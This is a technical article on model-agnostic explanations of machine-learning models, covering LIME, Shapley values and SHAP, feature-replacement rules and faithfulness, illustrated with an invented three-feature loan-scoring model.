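# Model-agnostic explanations of single predictions, subgroups and whole models, and how reliable they are

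## What a model-agnostic explanation is and what makes it faithful

A model-agnostic explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves using only its inputs and outputs. Banks, hospitals and web companies run models that outsiders cannot inspect and that even their builders find hard to interpret, because the models consist of millions of numerical weights or thousands of branching rules. To explain such a model, an analyst feeds it altered copies of an input, records how the output changes, and summarizes the changes in a form people can understand, such as a score for each feature, a short rule or a curve. Because the analyst doesn't need to see inside the model, the same procedure works on a decision tree, a neural network or a system that answers over the internet. Model-specific methods instead use the weights, gradients or structure of one family of models.

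*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) lists forerunners of model-agnostic explanation, including a 1996 paper by Craven and Shavlik, who extracted decision trees from trained neural networks. In 2001 Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence, a curve of the model's average output as one feature varies. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for inputs near the one being explained. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. By June 2020, Friedman's paper had 10,353 citations, the LIME paper 3,236 and the SHAP paper 1,212, according to *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021). Friedman's paper also introduced gradient boosting, which probably accounts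 for much of its lead.

### The black-box setting

A model-agnostic explanation involves a model f, an input x made up of feature values, and a numerical output to explain. The explanation method can query the model, which means submitting any altered copy of x (a perturbation) and reading the output. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish it from grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access, which gives full view of the weights, activations and gradients and allows further training.

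The analyst must choose which numerical output to explain. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the class that the model predicted for x, and the analyst uses the probability of that same class for the altered inputs, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) do in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A chatbot returns text, so the analyst has to convert it to a number. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how close the answer to an altered prompt was to the original answer. They therefore explained that similarity, and scoring the text differently could have given a different explanation.

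A small invented model for scoring loan applications makes this concrete. It uses three features, each equal to +1 or −1: the term T of the loan (+1 for long, −1 for short), the type of applicant B (+1 for a business, −1 for a private person) and savings S (+1 for some, −1 for none). The features are independent and both values of each are equally likely. The score is

f = 0.5 + 0.3·T·B + 0.1·S

and the lender approves any application that scores at least 0.5. A business with savings that asks for a long loan, the applicant (+1, +1, +1), gets 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. The eight possible applicants score as follows.

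| Loan and applicant | With savings | Without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Long term, business | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Short term, private | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Long term, private | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Short term, business | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The product T·B is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. A long term raises the score by 0.6 for a business and lowers it by 0.6 for a private applicant. Savings add 0.2 in every row, but this never moves an applicant across the 0.5 threshold. The score and the decision are different outputs, so a correct explanation of the score includes savings and a correct explanation of the decision does not.

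### Why accept the limit, and what it costs

Model-agnostic methods are often the only option for outsiders because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the makers of closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini withhold the internals. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should get at least query access, since it exposes no proprietary code or data, lets one standard audit serve many algorithms, and yields evidence that an auditor can attribute to the deployed system itself.

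Model-agnostic explanations also make it easier to compare different kinds of model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained how two sentiment classifiers judged the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression on single words, and the other was a neural network that used numerical encodings of whole sentences. The two models have little in common internally to compare, but both explanations gave a weight for each word. They showed that the neural network's positive prediction relied on "not" and "bad" together. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) recommends using such comparisons as a check, by fitting several families of model to the same data and seeing whether the interpretations agree.

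The first drawback is the number of queries. One LIME explanation takes about 1,000, so explaining 50 examples takes 50,000, which Liu and colleagues priced at more than $100 on GPT-4o. The exact calculation behind SHAP can take even more because it considers every subset of the features, and Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) note in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Eight queries cover every possible input to the loan model, but covering every input to a model with thirty two-valued features would take over a billion. In practice, the analyst therefore samples, and the explanation varies somewhat with the sample.

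The second limitation is that queries don't show how the model computes its output. Suppose one programmer implements the loan model as the formula above, another as a lookup table with eight entries, and a third as a rule that first checks whether T equals B. An auditor cannot tell the three apart with any number of queries. Casper and colleagues add that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. An auditor can find an input on which the system fails, but cannot infer from good answers to other inputs that no such input exists.

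These two audit papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur ask for query access as a minimum and concede that it cannot reveal some things, such as the developer's intentions. Casper and colleagues' strongest points concern rare failures and hidden mechanisms. Queries can in principle settle the more modest question of which features moved one applicant's score.

### One prediction, a subgroup, the whole model

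An instance explanation accounts for a model's output on a single input. A subgroup explanation describes how the model behaves on part of the data, such as private applicants, and a global explanation describes how it behaves on all the data. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) links instance explanations with trust in a prediction and global explanations with trust in a model.

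It is tempting to expect the levels to agree, with the global explanation as a sort of summary of the rest. In the loan model they do not:

- For the applicant (+1, +1, +1), the long term helped. With a short term the score would have been 0.3 instead of 0.9.
- For private applicants, a long term hurts. It lowers the score by 0.6, with or without savings.
- Over all applicants, the term makes no difference on average. The mean score is 0.5 for long loans and 0.5 for short ones.

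All three statements are true, and they seem contradictory only if we leave out which applicants each one describes. Averaging also distorts the ranking of features. Having savings raises the mean score from 0.4 to 0.6, while the term and the applicant type each have an average effect of zero. A global ranking by average effect therefore puts savings first, although the term and the applicant type determine every decision.

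In both simulated and real data, an average effect curve can hide differences in how a feature affects predictions. Molnar and colleagues generated data in which the outcome falls by 6 for each unit of one feature when a second feature is negative, and rises by 6 otherwise. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) on 1,000 observations, and the curve for the first feature's average effect was almost flat. In data on bicycle hire, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, found that the hour of the day affects predicted rentals differently on working and non-working days, and that the single average curve hides this. They propose splitting the data into regions where the individual effects are similar, so that each region's average represents its members.

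*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. This test is useful for judging how much is lost when an explanation at one level is used in place of one at another. An observer who knows only that the term has no average effect would predict that switching it leaves the score unchanged, which is wrong for all eight applicants.

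### What faithfulness is, and what it is not

Researchers define faithfulness in two ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Shanklin and colleagues ask that it accurately reflect the model's behaviour for a particular input. The difference matters for model-agnostic methods because models with identical behaviour may compute it differently, as the three versions of the loan model do. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that a whole group of tests for language models examine only outputs, so they measure whether the outputs are consistent with each other and not the model's inner reasoning. That seems right, and it means that the most a model-agnostic explanation can achieve is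 agreement between what someone asserts about the model and what the model does when queried.

Even this needs a definite claim to check. "This business got its loan because of the long term" could mean two things. One is that the approval depends on the term, which is true, since a short term would have lowered the score to 0.3. The other is that a long term is enough for approval, which is false, since private applicants with long loans never score above 0.3. A long term and business status together are enough, giving 0.7 even without savings. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of important features leaves open which meaning applies, and that the purpose of the explanation has to settle it. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, had similarly found that even trivial models often have more than one correct explanation of a single prediction in terms of input features.

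Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will deviate from the model somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs instead of collecting counterexamples.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with four other things.

**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Suppose a private applicant without savings asks for a long loan, scores 0.1 and is refused. "You have no savings" is a plausible reason, but with savings the score would have been 0.3 and the lender would still have refused. A short term would have brought approval. An applicant who trusted the plausible reason would save money, apply again and be refused again. US lenders must by law give the principal reasons for a refusal, and under the official reading of the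 rules, which Shanklin and colleagues examine, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. People are poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

**Stability** is how little an explanation changes when the analyst recomputes it, shifts the input slightly or retrains the model. A program that printed "savings decided it" for every applicant would be perfectly stable but always wrong. A faithful account of the long term's effect has to reverse when the applicant changes from a business to a private person, because the model's behaviour reverses. Instability proves an error only when two runs on the same model and input give different values for the same quantity, because at least one value must then be wrong. Retraining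 produces a new model, so a faithful explanation may have to change.

**The model's accuracy** is separate from an explanation's faithfulness, since an explanation can be faithful to a wrong prediction. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on twenty features of pure noise to predict a target unrelated to any of them. The model overfitted, picking up chance patterns in its training data. A SHAP-based measure gave weight to the features the model was using. A second measure, which records how much accuracy on new data drops when a feature's values are shuffled, showed no feature to be relevant. Both results were correct, because the model relied on those features but they did not help it predict the target on new data.

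Mistaking a faithful explanation for **causal truth about the world** is the confusion with the worst consequences. Camburu recounts a case in which hospital data showed that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others, because doctors knew they were at higher risk and treated them faster and more intensively. If a model learns this pattern, a faithful explanation will show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, which is correct about the model but dangerous as medical advice. High accuracy does not prevent this problem. Molnar and colleagues fitted a linear model that accounted for 94% of the variation in its target, yet it gave weights of nearly equal size to five features, three of which were not causes of the target.

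Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in either the model or the explanation would close this gap. Testing a model compares its predictions with outcomes, and testing an explanation compares it with the model. Neither test examines how the outcomes come about, so even perfect results on both would not establish the mechanism. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses, but the support for those hypotheses must come from established theory, systems whose structure scientists already know, or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

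## Choosing how the input is varied

Most models cannot score an incomplete input. The loan model needs a term, an applicant type and a savings value, so an analyst who wants to know what savings contributed has to replace the savings value with something else, and the answer depends on the replacement. The business with savings that asked for a long loan scored 0.9. If the analyst replaces its savings value with "no savings", the score falls to 0.7 and savings seem to contribute 0.2. If the analyst instead averages over applicants with and without savings, the score is 0.8 and savings seem to contribute 0.1.

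### Three choices behind an explanation

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published methods, including LIME and SHAP, all remove features and record the effect on the model. Three choices define each method: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarize the results.

The behaviour can be the output for one input, the model's error on that input, or its error over a whole dataset, which gives a global explanation. The summary matters because there are too many possible subsets of features for anyone to read through. The simplest summary removes one feature at a time. If the analyst averages over the possible values of the removed feature, the applicant above gets 0.3 for the term, 0.3 for being a business and 0.1 for savings. These numbers add up to 0.7, although the applicant scored only 0.4 above the average of 0.5,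 because the interaction between term and applicant type is counted twice. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders in which features can be revealed, are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1. A number like this for each feature is called an attribution. Other methods fit a simple model to the results or search for a small set of features that produces a high score by itself.

Any way of removing features can be combined with any choice of model behaviour to explain and any way of summarising the results, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining these choices. When two methods disagree about a prediction, it therefore helps to check first whether they replace features in the same way. If they don't, they measure different quantities, and both may be right.

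### Rules for replacing a feature

In the formulas below, k stands for the values the analyst keeps, m for the original values of the removed features, M for randomly drawn replacements, and E for an average over the draws. The draws come from reference data, usually the training data or a sample of past cases.

| Rule | Output after removal | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(k, r) | One chosen value r, such as zero, the mean or grey |
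| Marginal | E[f(k, M)] | Values from the reference data, regardless of k |
| Conditional | E[f(k, M), given k] | Values from cases that share k |
| Blurring | f(k, blurred m) | A smoothed copy of the removed pixels |
| Filling in | f(k, g(k)) | Pixels that a generative model g paints to fit the rest |

A fixed baseline needs only one query per subset and gives the same result every time. But the baseline has to be neutral, and often no neutral value exists. If the analyst chooses "has savings", the explanation attributes none of our applicant's score to savings. The mean can also mislead when the output doesn't change linearly with the input. Suppose the analyst explains the approval instead of the score. A term halfway between long and short gives a score of 0.6, which the lender would approve, so the term seems irrelevant even though a short term leads to a refusal.

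The marginal rule avoids invented values and needs no model of the data. It draws all the removed features from the same past case, so they fit each other but may not fit the features the analyst kept. A variant draws each removed feature separately, so the removed features may not fit each other either. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) still rated this variant's explanations the clearest, but those ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

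The conditional rule keeps the altered inputs realistic, and probability theory supports it. Covert and colleagues treat the output after removal as an estimate of the outcome for someone about whom we know only k. They prove that the only rule consistent with the actual distribution of the data is to average the full predictions, weighting each by how often its values for the removed features occur with k. On this view, the marginal rule is a shortcut that works when features are independent, and a mean baseline is a rougher shortcut that also requires the model to be linear.

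Some common procedures do not fully remove information from the input. Blurring an image hides fine detail but leaves large objects such as mountains recognizable. For tables, LIME replaces a category with a different one, so "removing" savings from our applicant always changes the entry to "no savings" and gives a score of 0.7. The same procedure gives 0.9 for an otherwise identical applicant without savings. If savings were truly removed, both applicants should get the same score.

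### A copied feature

In the loan data so far the features are independent, and the marginal and conditional rules agree. Now add a fourth column D that is an exact copy of S, perhaps because two departments both record savings. The model never reads D. For the same applicant, with the term and applicant type kept, the rules give these scores:

| Savings columns kept | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
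|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| S only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D only | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rules differ only in the third row. Under the marginal rule, the analyst still averages over both values of S when D is known. Under the conditional rule, D = +1 means that S must also be +1. Whichever of the two columns comes first in the order then gets the full 0.10 and the other gets 0, so S and D each have a Shapley value of 0.05. The marginal rule gives S 0.10 and D 0. The term and the applicant type get 0.15 each under both rules.

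### Should an unread feature get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example to argue that the conditional rule is wrong. They treat the model's inputs as the causes of its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. On this view, we should find the effect of one input by setting its value and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged, which is the marginal rule. If we observe the value instead of setting it, we also learn about the other inputs, so their effects get mixed in. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule in 2017 but used the marginal rule as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider the rule used in the software correct and the theoretical definition wrong.

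Their experiments add little to the argument because the marginal rule was almost certain to do better. They compared both rules with a "true" attribution in linear models, which they defined as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. This is the same formula that the marginal rule gives for a linear model.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the marginal rule relies on off-distribution inputs, which are unlike any the model was trained on. In our example, it feeds the model applicants with S = +1 and D = −1, who cannot exist. The loan formula behaves sensibly there, but a trained model might not. If we add the term 0.4·(S − D) to the formula, every real applicant gets the same score as before, because S − D is always zero for them, so the new formula fits the training data equally well. The marginal rule now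 gives S 0.5 and D −0.4, while the conditional rule still gives 0.05 to each. A different multiplier would change the marginal rule's numbers again.

Frye and colleagues showed a similar effect on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the sex field. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Its marginal score for sex dropped to zero, while the two networks' conditional scores for sex were similar. The zero correctly shows that the new network does not respond to the sex field. Its predictions still vary with sex, though, because it can get nearly the same information from other fields, and an auditor who relied on the marginal score alone would miss this.

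In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with twenty features each. In 99% of the points, all the features clustered around the same value. In the remaining outliers, the first five features clustered around the opposite value. A detector found every outlier. A correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores, but the marginal rule failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional rule failed far less often. The marginal rule had mixed values from different points, which created new outliers. This experiment is better evidence than the linear-model comparison, because the right answer follows from how the outliers were made. However, the conditional rule had an advantage it lacks in practice, because the researchers knew the true distribution and could sample from it.

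Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on what one is studying. A refused loan applicant, for example, wants to know about the lender's model. The researchers trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and set hypothetical applicants' features to the average one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed marginal rankings than when they followed conditional ones. As in the linear-model comparison, the test favours the marginal rule because that rule ranks features in such a model by how much setting them to the average would change the output.

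A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional rule found more of the 40 genes than the marginal rule because it shared credit with genes the lasso had left out. The marginal rule did about as well when applied to a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

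The division into model and data is useful, but it doesn't fully answer Frye and colleagues, because someone who studies only the model must still decide whether its behaviour on impossible applicants matters. That behaviour matters if a person could submit such a form. Otherwise, the 0.5 and −0.4 above describe cases that will never occur. The conditional rule, meanwhile, makes the scores depend on which columns the analyst lists. In a mortality model that Chen and colleagues fitted to health-survey data, adding body mass index to the explanation reduced the importance of the other features, even though the model never used body mass index.

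The marginal rule dominates recent research and the most widely used SHAP software, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that it is also the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees. Many users have probably never chosen a rule themselves, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says this choice is often the most consequential one in this kind of explanation.

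### What realistic inputs cost

Reference data rarely contain enough cases that match the kept values exactly, so the conditional rule has to be estimated. One approach draws the missing values from similar records, a fitted distribution or a generative model. Another trains a separate model to predict the explained model's output from the kept features alone. Frye and colleagues tried both and found the separate model more accurate, with about a tenth as many queries, but it has to be retrained for every model explained.

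Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, reduced the computation needed for training by using TabPFN, a network that was pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets and can make predictions from a new table without retraining. TabPFN gave the best estimates in most of their tests and was only slightly worse in the rest, and it ran in a fraction of the time. They used only datasets small enough to go through every subset of features. Methods that assumed a normal distribution did better than TabPFN in a simulation with normally distributed features, but their estimates got notably worse when the data followed another distribution.

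For images, *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) replaces LIME's flat patches of colour with content painted by a generative model. In one photograph of a band-aid, LIME ranked the band-aid first with painted content, but not with any of eight ways of choosing a flat colour. Across 10,000 photographs, the painted images scored 6.7 on a standard measure of distance from real images, against 30.5 for flat colour. An older painting model scored 56.5, so generated content is not always more realistic than flat colour.

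The painting model can also put back what the analyst wanted to remove. When a mask left the edges of some rose hips visible, the model redrew them. Widening the mask by a few pixels fixed this. Lindl and colleagues scored explanations by cropping each image to the highlighted region and checking whether the classifier still recognized it, with a bonus for small crops. The average score improved from −1.63 to −1.82, where lower is better. An explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.4, and agreement between repeated runs fell from 0.89 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. That seems a modest gain for nearly three times the computing time. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) also objects that the painting model is itself a black box. If an explanation looks odd, either model could be the cause.

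An analyst can also leave the inputs unrealistic and correct the outputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) shows that models typically give badly calibrated probabilities for commonly used perturbations, so the probabilities don't match how often the predictions are correct. It proposes recalibrating the model for the perturbations in use. The explanation then describes the recalibrated outputs, which the analyst ought to mention if the deployed model doesn't use them.

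### Checking the inputs before explaining

An analyst can catch many of these problems before computing any attribution. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) distinguishes unusual but possible inputs from impossible ones, and the two need different checks.

1. State which inputs the explanation is about. For a refusal letter, these might be the applications that real people could submit. A security test might deliberately include malformed ones.
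2. List the hard constraints, which no input in that population can break. Age cannot be negative, nobody works more than 168 hours a week, and in the loan data D must equal S. Limits on who was surveyed don't belong on this list. A census dataset may leave out 16-year-olds, but they exist.
3. Generate the altered inputs and count the share that break a constraint. Preserving the correlations between features is no substitute for this check: in Burger's test on census data, nearly three-quarters of the generated inputs were impossible with or without it.
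4. Compare the remaining inputs with real cases from the intended population. Burger measured the distance from each generated input to its nearest real records and flagged those further away than 90% of a separate set of real cases.

If too many inputs fail, the analyst can change the replacement rule or vary linked features together. In the loan data, replacing only one of S and D breaks the constraint in half of the draws. Replacing both with values from the same past applicant never breaks it, and the pair then gets 0.10 under either rule. This result doesn't show which of the two columns the model uses. To find out, the analyst has to query the model with impossible applicants, and the explanation has to disclose this.

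## Explaining one prediction with feature scores

After choosing how to replace features, the analyst has to condense many altered outputs into one score per feature. LIME and SHAP both give a short list of signed scores, but the scores mean different things, and the two methods can rank the loan model's features differently.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, a four-step method based on this idea.

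1. Describe the input with on/off features. Each one is 1 if an altered copy keeps that part of the input and 0 if the copy changes it. In a text the parts are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels. For a number in a table, LIME checks whether the copy's value stays in the same quarter of the training data.
2. Make N altered copies by switching off random features, and query the model on each copy.
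3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using at most K features. This is the local surrogate, and its coefficients are the attributions.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the copies. z is a copy as the model receives it, z′ is the same copy as a list of on/off features, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For a linear surrogate, the penalty is zero up to K features and infinite beyond that. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is a width the user sets. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with a lasso and then refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

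The user therefore has several settings to choose, and each can change the result:

- The on/off features limit what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of image patches can explain that, because the colour is everywhere.
- N trades precision against cost. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. One prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.
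- The distance D and the width σ decide which copies count as near.
- K keeps the list short enough to read, but any feature beyond the limit disappears from it.

LIME can expose serious faults even with rough settings. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new examples. LIME showed that one of the classifier's predictions was based on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would not hold elsewhere, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

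### The weighting can change the ranking

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so we can query all of them and measure the effect of the width without sampling noise. Take the applicant (+1, +1, +1), a business with savings that asks for a long loan and scores 0.9. Switching a feature off flips its value. The original has weight 1, and each flip multiplies a copy's weight by q, so a copy with two flips has weight q². This is LIME's exponential weight with D² equal to the number of flips and q = exp(−1/σ²), so q is close to 1 when the width σ is large.

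The table gives the coefficients for features that take the values +1 and −1, as in the loan formula. Using 1 and 0 instead would double every coefficient but not change the ranking.

| q | Term | Applicant type | Savings | Surrogate's score for the applicant | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 10% |
| 1/3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.825 | 45% |
| 1/9 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.888 | 79% |

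Savings have the same effect for every applicant, so their coefficient does not depend on q. The coefficient of the term is 0.3·(1 − q)/(1 + q), where (1 − q)/(1 + q) is the weighted average of B over the copies. At q = 1, businesses and private applicants have equal weight, so the opposite effects of a long term cancel. As q shrinks, businesses make up most of the total weight. Savings rank first when q is above one-half, and the term and the applicant type rank first when it is below.

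Each row is the correct fit to its own neighbourhood. "LIME ranked savings first" therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the width.

The last column measures how well the surrogate matches the model on the weighted copies. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting such an estimate with the explanation, and a figure as low as 10% is a clear warning that the surrogate fits poorly. A surrogate that fits well near the explained case can still be wrong further away. At q = 1/9, the surrogate gives a score of −0.07 to a private applicant with savings who wants a short loan, while the model gives 0.9.

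### What the coefficients measure

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out in *Explaining the Explainer* what LIME's coefficients for numerical features converge to as the number of copies grows, assuming that the explained model is linear and the copies follow a normal distribution. Each coefficient approaches the model's own coefficient multiplied by a factor that depends on the width and on where the input lies. This is partly reassuring, since the coefficients of features the model ignores end up near zero and the result stabilizes with enough copies.

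But the factor differs between features. In one experiment, the model was 10·x₁ − 10·x₂, and eight other features had no effect on its output. LIME's coefficients for the two active features were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both affect the output equally strongly. When Garreau and von Luxburg lowered the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

The on/off features cause this. A feature counts as "off" whether its value moves above or below its quarter of the data, so the coefficient compares the average prediction inside the quarter with the average across both sides of it. At one width the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero. An analyst who chooses that width could hide an important feature, deliberately or by accident. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the explained input generally differs from the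 model's, however many copies LIME draws.

Garreau and von Luxburg first analysed a slightly simplified LIME. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), covers the default software and confirms the favourable result for linear models. For models that divide the inputs into boxes, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead. The default width grows with the number of features. For the loan model's three features, it puts q above one-half, so LIME would rank savings first for an applicant whose approval doesn't depend on savings.

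In *Explaining any black box model using real data*, Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023) fit the surrogate to existing cases instead of artificial copies, using a method named SLISE. It looks for a linear model that passes exactly through the explained prediction and matches the black box, within a tolerance, on as many real cases as possible. The user sets this tolerance instead of a width, and the black box never receives an unrealistic input.

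But the largest matching group may not be close to the applicant being explained. In the loan model, three different surrogates each match six of the eight applicants perfectly. The coefficient for the term is +0.3 in two of them and −0.3 in the third, so our applicant could not learn from SLISE alone whether the long term helped.

### Shapley values: dividing the score among the features

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a model explanation the features are the players. Write v(A) for the model's output when the analyst keeps only the features in a set A and replaces the rest. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

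φᵢ = Σ [ |A|!·(d − |A| − 1)! / d! ]·[ v(A with i) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of features that leaves out i, and |A| is the number of features in A. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in A come before i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to A.

For the applicant (+1, +1, +1), averaging over the replaced features gives these values:

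- With nothing kept, v is 0.5. It is still 0.5 if we keep only the term or only the applicant type.
- Keeping the term and the applicant type together gives 0.8.
- Savings add 0.1 to any of these.

The term's Shapley value is a weighted average of what it adds to each of the four sets that leave it out. It adds nothing to the empty set (weight 1/3) or to savings alone (weight 1/6). It adds 0.3 to the applicant type alone (weight 1/6) and 0.3 to applicant type plus savings (weight 1/3). The total is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.15 for the applicant type and 0.10 for savings. The three values sum to 0.4, which is the applicant's score of 0.9 minus the average score of 0.5.

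Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions at once:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the output with every feature replaced (efficiency).
- Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same attribution (symmetry).
- A feature that never changes the output gets zero (dummy).
- If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs (linearity).

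Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this result to machine learning under the name SHAP. They also stressed consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before. They showed that LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values and so violate consistency, efficiency or both. At q = 1/3, the coefficients in the LIME table equal the Shapley values, but the surrogate's output still differs from the applicant's score by 0.075.

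The uniqueness proof applies to a given value function v. Marginal and conditional replacement define v differently, so they can still give different Shapley values. The conditions determine how to divide the 0.4 among the features, but they don't establish that this division is what a refused applicant needs to know.

### What the equal split hides

Suppose a second lender uses the formula

g = 0.5 + 0.15·T + 0.15·B + 0.1·S

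This model also gives our applicant 0.9, with Shapley values of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. The two explanations are identical, but asking for a short loan would lower the business's score to 0.6 with the second lender, which would still approve it, and to 0.3 with the first, which would refuse it.

The two models have different interaction scores. For two features, the interaction score is the effect of keeping both minus the effects of keeping each alone. In the first model, keeping both the term and the applicant type raises the model's score by 0.3, and keeping either alone has no effect, so the interaction is 0.3. In the second model, keeping both raises the score by 0.3 and keeping either alone raises it by 0.15, so the interaction is zero.

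Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, prove a general form of this relation. They approximate v by a polynomial with a term for each feature and for any chosen groups of features. A feature's Shapley value is then its own term plus an equal share of every group term it belongs to. In the first loan model, the loan's length has an individual term of 0 and receives half of the 0.3 group term. In the second, its individual term is 0.15.

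A feature's own effect and its share of an interaction can cancel. This happens if the analyst compares our applicant with one fixed case, a private person without savings who wants a short loan. The term and the applicant type each lower the score by 0.6 alone, but their interaction raises it by 1.2. Each feature gets half of that increase, so both Shapley values are zero. Someone who saw only these values would conclude that neither feature affected the score.

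Interaction scores make the list longer, since ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, before counting larger groups. An analyst can report only the few pairs with the largest scores beside the ordinary attributions, which is enough to distinguish the two lenders.

### From every set of features to a sample

Exact calculation needs v(A) for all 2^d sets of features, which is 4,096 sets for twelve features and more than a million for twenty. Each v(A) may also take several queries to the model. One benchmark described below averages over 50 reference cases, so each v(A) takes 50 queries.

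The simplest shortcut is to draw random orders, reveal the features one at a time in each order, and average what each feature adds. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, uses a regression instead. It fits a function that gives every feature a fixed contribution, and it weights each set A by

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |A|)·|A|·(d − |A|) ]

where C(d, |A|) is the number of sets of that size. The fitted function must match v exactly when all features are kept and when none are. If the regression covers every set, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. If it covers a sample, they are estimates, and each evaluation helps to estimate all the features at once.

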